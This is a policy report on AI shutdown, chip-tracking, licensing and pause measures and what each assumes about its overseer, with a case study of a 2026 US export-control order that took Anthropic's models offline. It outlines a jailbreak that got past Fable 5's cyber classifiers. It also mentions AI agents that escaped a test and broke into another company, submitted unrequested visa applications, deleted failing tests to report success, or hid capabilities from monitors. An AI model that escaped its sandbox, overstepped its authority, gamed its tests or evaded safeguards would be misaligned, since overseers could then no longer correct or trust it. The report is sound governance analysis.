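# What AI shutdown, surveillance and chip-tracking measures assume about the governments and companies that run them

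## Four kinds of AI control and what each assumes about the authority behind it

Most of the ways that governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed to stop an AI system that turns out to be dangerous belong to one of four groups. A shutdown power lets someone switch off a running system or the chips it runs on. Chip tracking lets an authority find out where specialised AI chips are and who owns them. Licensing requires developers to get permission before they train or release a powerful system. A pause halts development across a country or the whole world, possibly for decades. All four need an overseer, meaning a government, agency, international body or company with the power to watch, permit or halt.

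A control strong enough to stop a dangerous AI can also stop a harmless one. An official who can cut off a data centre that runs a rogue system can also cut off one that serves a rival company or an opposition newspaper. Proposals for such controls therefore rest on an often unstated premise, the trustworthy-overseer assumption, that whoever holds the control will use it only for its declared safety purpose. Governments have begun to use such powers. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic took its two newest models offline to comply with a US export-control directive, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

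### What the controls act on

The controls target frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers first train a model, using an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers called weights. They then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Both stages need compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Most proposed controls are therefore meant to take effect before training finishes.

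Compute attracts regulators because it is physical. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, but chips have to sit somewhere and draw power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that sellers can refuse a customer, that regulators can measure computing power, and that a few firms dominate the key steps of production. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated the manufacture of the most advanced chips as of 2023, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). This concentration makes control feasible, but it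 also means that very few states could act as overseer and that most countries would be subject to controls held by others.

The main reason for wanting such controls is misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. It emerges from training, and nobody can read the weights well enough to be certain how the model would act in situations unlike those it trained on. If such a system became far more capable than people, it might disempower them permanently. They report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. Another reason for controls is that people might misuse AI, for instance to design biological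 weapons.

### Four steps and four assumptions

Each measure is a chain of four steps: detecting a danger or a breach of the rules, deciding whether it justifies action, carrying out the decision, and reviewing it afterwards with the power to reverse it. Different bodies often handle different steps, so trusting "the overseer" usually means trusting several organisations. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI itself as a chain that runs across borders from the model to the compute, the application and the deployment, with no organisation in control of it all.

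Trust in an overseer has four parts, which discussions of AI policy often merge. Good intentions means that the overseer wants to use the power only for safety. Competence means that the overseer can tell a dangerous system from a safe one and act in time. Security means that no intruder, whether a thief, a foreign intelligence service or an AI system, can take over the controls. Continuity means that the next holder of the power will be like the present one.

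Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. An honest and skilled agency may still lose its signing keys to a foreign spy. The remedies also differ. A court can restrain a dishonest official but can't recover a stolen key, and better cryptography doesn't protect against misuse by the key's rightful owner. Continuity is the easiest assumption to overlook. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report very large training runs to the government, and in January 2025, as Ansari recounts, a new administration revoked it with another order. A new administration may also keep a power it inherits and find more uses for it, without any change in the law.

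### Shutdown

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what an emergency shutdown would involve. Authorities would find the hardware running a rogue system, for example by tracing its internet address, and slow the system's spread with identity checks at cloud providers and online financial services. They would then switch the machines off, which is fairly simple if the system has stayed inside data centres. If it has reached large numbers of personal computers, the remaining ideas include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but it is unclear whether these would work.

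Detection assumes that the overseer is competent enough to trace the harm to the right machines. The decision to shut them down also assumes good intentions, since an emergency leaves little time to contest the evidence. Execution assumes that the switch is secure, at least if it works remotely. The list has no step for appealing a shutdown or turning a system back on, so review depends on the overseer or a successor being willing to admit a mistake.

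A second approach builds the switch into the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread through each processor. Ansari explains that every block needs a fresh cryptographic authorisation from time to time. When its allowance runs out, the block halts the circuit it guards and the chip stops working. Chips therefore stop unless the overseer keeps authorising them. That suits an emergency, but an agency that had lost its keys, staff or budget could halt chips without deciding to. Faulty blocks could also stop legitimate work, and outsiders could trust the design only after investigating in detail how the maker designs and manufactures the chips and supplies the keys.

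### Chip tracking

In the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues sketch, the manufacturer would give each advanced AI chip a unique identifier. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect missing chips and establish who is liable. Some designs add a location check that times signals between the chip and known servers. The response to a missing chip may be a fine, a refusal to sell more, or what Ansari calls region locking, which disables a chip if nobody can verify where it is.

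Tracking looks milder than a kill switch because most of the time it only collects information, but it assumes that the authority can keep that valuable information secure. Sastry and colleagues discuss a related measure, compulsory reports of large training runs, and expect the regulator's files to become a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state espionage. They add that a single employee who moves between the regulator and a competing firm could cause substantial damage.

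Creating a chip registry assumes that the officials who decide on it have good intentions. Some argue that before anyone builds one, governments should explain how corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse it. Carrying out the controls takes competence, since a region lock that misjudges a chip's location punishes an owner who has done nothing wrong. Review depends on access, because owners can correct a false entry only if they can see it. These conditions must hold over time, because the registry will outlast the officials who promised to use it narrowly.

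### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer must apply to an authority for permission to proceed, and an auditor examines the developer or its model before the authority decides. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that the hardware itself would enforce. A developer that passes an audit receives an operating licence, a signed digital permission without which its chips will not carry out, say, a very large training run. The licence expires after a set time, so the authority can revoke it by not issuing another. In a similar scheme that Ansari reports, a chip whose licence has lapsed drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

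The same work distinguishes general rules from discretionary licences, a distinction that matters for all four measures. A general rule, such as a training limit that applies equally to every chip, gives whoever makes it little opportunity to single anyone out. A licence lets the issuer target one developer for conduct that the chips cannot detect. The issuer can use that power against a company that breaks the law, but just as easily against one that has annoyed a minister. Requiring signatures from several governments would reduce this danger.

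The deciding step therefore depends mostly on good intentions. The auditor's step depends on competence, and the science behind it is limited. Barnett points out that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that nobody can easily translate their results into a level of risk. Execution depends on the security of the signing keys. Review can fail because, unless the law requires reasons, a licence that expires leaves no order for a court to examine. A developer that must apply again next year also has a motive not to complain about this year's decision.

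### Pause

A pause combines the other three measures and applies them everywhere. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

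Intelligence agencies, police forces and inspectors would detect offending projects, with help from whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would make decisions. States would enforce them, first through diplomacy and sanctions and then, if those failed, by disrupting the project. The conditions for ending the pause remain open to debate, but they may include a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years.

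Detection assumes that agencies with new access to data centres and scientists will look only for forbidden AI work. The deciding step assumes competence that no one yet has, because, as the draft concedes, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. It also puts two rival governments in charge, and their rivalry gives each a reason to catch the other cheating but little reason to protect a third country or its own citizens. Enforcement by sabotage or sanctions assumes that the evidence is sound and that nobody has planted it. The body that holds the power also reviews the pause, and since the pause may last for decades, both governments have to keep to the arrangement through many changes of leadership.

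Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their plan could enable authoritarianism. They accept that some of its elements are open to abuse, but argue that the present course is worse because it may leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligent system. They also propose shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Even if the present course is worse, that is a reason to accept the risk of an untrustworthy council and doesn't reduce that risk.

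### Abuse and neglect

An overseer can fail through abuse, by halting something that should run, or through neglect, by not halting something that should stop. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, all of which lead to neglect. They include chip smuggling, training methods that spread the work over many small clusters, lobbying by AI companies, and states refusing inspection. The list does not include a government that keeps the ability and uses it against its opponents, although Barnett says the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is largely the infrastructure for halting it.

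Defenders of strong controls have a good reason to worry about neglect before abuse. Barnett rates company influence and weak enforcement as reversible, but the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Abuse can also become permanent if a regime uses its control of AI to make itself impossible to remove.

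The two failures can also have the same cause. An agency influenced by a large developer may approve that developer's risky model and block a competitor's safe one. A safeguard against one failure can also make the other more likely. Sastry and colleagues note that requiring several parties to approve a large training run stops any one of them from taking a dangerous step alone, but also lets each of them block a useful one.

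### The 2024 warning

Supporters of compute governance share these concerns. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, published a paper that became a standard reference for the case that governments should act on compute. The same paper warned that compute governance could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". It defined policymakers as "(ideally legitimate) authorities", and much of this report concerns that qualification in brackets.

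On security, the paper also warned that criminals or misaligned AI systems might hijack a remote disabling mechanism meant to stop them. On competence, it predicted that technical thresholds would go out of date quickly and recommended that regulators review them at least once a year. On continuity, a footnote said that existing computing providers did not seem to use their position for political ends but might in future.

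Its first remedy was to regulate narrowly. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a regulator could leave ordinary computers alone. It also recommended using privacy-preserving technology, and imposing advance controls only for harms too large for later penalties to address. Its legal safeguards included judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports. These safeguards work where courts and inspectors are independent of the government, which means the overseer is already fairly trustworthy.

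Later proposals repeat the warning but call for greater powers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international governmental authority, but argue that waiting would require even more intrusive measures. Ansari finds that the mechanisms that are strongest at verification and enforcement also raise the most severe political objections, and that better engineering alone cannot remove those objections.

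| Measure | Power it confers | What it assumes about the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | To stop a system, a data centre or individual chips at short notice | It finds the right target, keeps intruders away from the switch and restores service after a mistake |
| Chip tracking | To know who holds how much compute, and where | It keeps the records safe and uses them only for their declared purpose, as do its successors |
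| Licensing | To permit or refuse a particular developer, and to end permission by not renewing it | It can measure risk, and it treats allies and critics alike |
| Pause | To forbid a line of development and to monitor the chips and people that could continue it | It sets sensible limits under uncertainty and gives up the power when the danger has passed, under leaders not yet in office |

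## Shutdown by government order

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took two of its frontier models offline worldwide in response to a letter from the US Commerce Department. The department had no technical means of turning the models off itself, through the chips or otherwise. It relied on export-control law, which carries criminal and civil penalties. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

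### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, which lets trusted partners use the model for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that seem to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

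The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had both tested the safeguards before launch. It is less clear whether officials approved the release. A source close to the company told Axios that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026), while a person close to the company told Reuters that the government approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by iTnews). No law required approval. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to submit powerful models for testing, but agencies were still building the process.

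On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Officials consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about the finding, and on Friday they pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model.

The two sides disagree about how the order came about. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official calling export controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that officials had simply called and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Axios' source put that call at 1 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m.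 and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic knew of Amazon's finding because Amazon had notified it directly, but it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Even by the administration's account, the order came within a day of the first warning.

Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, seems to have wanted that result. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick answered, "That's the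 point." If the report is accurate, the Commerce Department used a power over foreign access to end American access as well. Allies also lost access, and Washington reportedly refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption.

### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at Commerce, uses these letters to tell individual companies that they now need a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the government does not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented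 in breadth because it covered every foreign person everywhere.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The order also shut out Canada and France, which makes that regulation an odd basis for it.

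The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the release legally counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa has legally exported them to India.

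Whether remote use of a model counts as an export is disputed. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt to a server and gets text back, while the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) considers what Commerce might lawfully control. The weights fit the export rules best because they are the technology itself, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff. Some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the rules. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous outputs. On this analysis, the legality of the order depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

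Past practice counts against Commerce. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to such access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Engineers can do this with great effort, yet the rules do not treat handing over the compiled program as a deemed export.

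No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### How serious the jailbreak was

Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked the models to review both for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked for fixes to the code, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris regards this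 as ordinary defensive work that nobody can block without making the model worse at repairing software.

On 12 June Anthropic said the technique had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

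The administration considered the jailbreak far more serious. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and a White House official told Politico that after the NSA's check they felt they had proof. The administration published no evidence with the order.

The government has a better argument than the ones its officials made in public. A safeguard that fails on a harmless request may also fail on a harmful one, so the weakness could matter even if the demonstration was trivial. Mowshowitz rejects this argument in this case but suggests testing it on real, unpatched software against which Mythos 5 can build an attack and weaker models cannot. The test is whether somebody using Amazon's technique can get that attack out of Fable 5. Anthropic's published comparison shows that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in the report, but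 it does not show what else Fable 5 might have done with the same kind of prompt.

### Amazon's role and the charge of retaliation

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Reports differ on how Amazon came to alert the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call about something else, and that officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Politico's source says Amazon was answering a request for feedback. The Financial Times reported that Jassy raised only broad concerns about frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor, so sabotage is an unlikely motive. But it also sells cloud services to public agencies, which gave it a reason to be helpful when officials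 asked.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department had treated safeguards as inadequate that its own specialists thought highly of.

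Many observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks had accused the company of scaremongering to capture its regulators. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

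The administration answered that no rival model had reached the level of Mythos, that Anthropic had taken a security problem too lightly, and that the earlier feuds were a separate matter. There is some support for this in the case of OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request that same month. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under pressure, although it was the only one to receive an order.

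Officials may also have had another motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that they acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched. It is not possible to tell from the available facts which motive prevailed. Officials who honestly feared cyberattacks could have sent the same letter as officials with a grudge, because the procedure required neither group to publish evidence or show that it had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

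### The terms of restoration

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

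A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the controls. Lutnick's wording, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, withdraws the 12 June controls on both models, although S&P Global later called this a partial reversal. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the conditions Anthropic had agreed to: detecting and reporting security risks, working with the government on release protocols for these and future models, and disclosing malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

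Anthropic's announcement of the same day does not mention possible new controls and lists more concessions. The company had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models, threat reports ahead of publication, dedicated research teams and significant computing power. Many of these concessions go well beyond repairing the flaw.

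### Eighteen days without a review

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. A developer would need these answers to comply with a rule or contest it.

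They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the 2018 act as requiring. Kessler testified in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not need one. Commerce both issued the order and, after private talks with Anthropic, decided when to end it. Anthropic had called the order disproportionate and said that it did not meet the standards of the fair statutory process that Amodei had advocated days earlier. The company still chose to negotiate. Bove points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. No independent body assessed the order while it was in force, although it was novel and its legal basis was doubtful.

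### The AI Kill Switch Act

One of the four signatories, the Democrat Ted Lieu, soon proposed a statutory shutdown power. He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July, a day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged that one of its agents had escaped a test and broken into the company Hugging Face.

The text on Lieu's website, dated 13 July, covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer at Reed Smith said few companies would reach that figure. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would hold the shutdown power, would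 also update these definitions every year and so help decide which companies it covers.

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. The Secretary could use emergency powers after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
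- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario occurs.

The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The definition is not limited to these examples and sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to report success has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and a Secretary looking for a pretext could find something similar in almost any widely used system. The low threshold also has a good purpose, because it lets the government stop a misaligned system before anyone dies.

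An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When writing the technical rules, the Secretary must consider graduated responses: slowing the system, disabling one capability, moving users to an earlier version, suspending the system or shutting it down. The Secretary does not have to try a milder step first. An order may also suspend particular accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service.

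The Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, decides after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their consent. Congress receives a report on each order. The bill sets no time limit on orders and no test for when one must end. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to reply. Silence counts as refusal, and the request does not suspend the order. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

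Violating the emergency provisions could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A year of the higher fine would total $7.3 billion, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. The Attorney General's power to seek a court order might therefore be the stronger threat.

### The June order under the bill

The bill would not have authorised the June order. Nobody has suggested that Fable 5 resisted a shutdown, hid anything or pursued a goal of its own. It did what Amazon's researchers asked during the kind of structured testing that the bill excludes. The bill may not have covered Fable 5 at all, because the model had been on sale for only three days and had no revenue in the previous year. Anthropic would qualify only if the revenue test counts a company's large models together.

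The bill also would not have prevented the order. It leaves export law unchanged, so Commerce could have sent the same letter under the same authorities. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to order a shutdown, or restrict the use of "is informed" letters.

If the government's complaint had met the definition of an incident, the new procedure would have required officials to tie the order to a defined event and report it to Congress. A prompt request for reconsideration would have been answered by 19 June, or counted as refused if no answer came, and a court could have examined the case. The models could still have stayed offline for all eighteen days or longer, because the official who gave the order is also the first to review it.

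The bill also does little about the misuse of models, the danger officials cited in June. The government can issue an emergency order only after an incident has happened, even if there is evidence of a serious risk. The bill appears not to cover systems that a laboratory uses only internally.

Lieu argues in his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill* that AI systems can now take actions such as moving money and can resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority and a process to shut down those that go rogue. Two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, back the bill, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. Rozenshtein had called in June for Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process, and the bill does better on process than on standards. It went to committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI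 Kill Switch Act* page still listed it there in late August 2026.

Some objections to the June order apply to any national kill switch. Moussouris argued that the order took tools away from defenders while attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models, which the United States cannot reach. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who warned that a country relying on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". The bill would give foreign users no right to contest an order, although a shutdown of an American model could cut them off too.

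## Licensing: favouritism, industry influence and bargaining over approval

A shutdown order stops a model that is already running, so an official has to act and will usually have to give some reason. Under a licensing system, a model stays off the market until an official approves it, so an official can block it by doing nothing. A frontier model earns most while it is ahead of its rivals, which may overtake it within months. A developer whose application waits that long can lose most of its advantage without ever receiving a decision it could challenge.

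The default of "no" also affects honest officials. There will be an inquiry if an official approves a model that later helps an attacker, but hardly anyone will notice what the public lost if the official holds back a harmless model for three months. Economists have long made this criticism of drug approval. It implies that even an agency with no political motive may delay too much.

Licensing can prevent harm, whereas an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to wait for an incident. By then a developer may have published the weights or a thief may have copied them. The United States has often regulated only after a disaster. It created the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Supporters of early controls doubt that society could recover in the same way from a mistake with a system more intelligent than people.

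### Approval without a licensing law

The US government already approves some releases informally. The executive order of 2 June invited testing through a voluntary 30-day review, as two members of Congress explained in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The order expressly did not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

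On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic had turned such requests into implicit threats. OpenAI received no order during its twelve-day wait, so it had nothing to appeal.

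The administration reportedly completed its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company must do to get approval. Without a known standard, a rejected company cannot show that it met the requirements or that a favoured rival failed to.

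Since the autumn, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force has dealt with the companies. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Two days later, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

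SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the White House. Before its release in September, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised doubts about enforcement. In December the companies accepted deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

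An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) found that these auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The SI Force could assign AI auditors in the same way, but a hostile official could then choose a company's auditor.

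### Three bills

Three proposals in Congress would give the government legal power to block AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
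|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | The regulator must approve a model before release | No binding federal safety standards | Safety standards set by the government |
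| Who can block | The regulator, by withholding approval | The government | The Commerce Secretary |

The MONITOR Act is a full licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. Its sponsor, Schiff, is mainly concerned about neglect by Congress. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that Congress failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves, and calls for truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

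The FRONTIER Act has changed repeatedly. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a June draft under which a state or federal attorney general would have gone to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release. By July, the bill let officials suspend a model's development or deployment themselves, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The July bill also set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says participating state attorneys general could enforce these fines, as could the federal one. State enforcement makes it less likely that a friendly administration lets a company off, but it does not help a company that a hostile administration has blocked.

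The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most discretion. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

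The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. During that period, the Secretary might be able to halt a model before any standards for judging the order had been published. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this authority as "targeted" and promises due process, but does not specify who would hear an appeal, how quickly, or what would stop a Secretary from using the power for partisan ends.

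All three proposals put the regulator in the department that stopped Anthropic's models in June, under a Secretary whom the president can dismiss. Outside verifiers can make it harder for that Secretary to invent a danger, but they cannot force the Secretary to approve a model promptly.

### Appeals and deadlines

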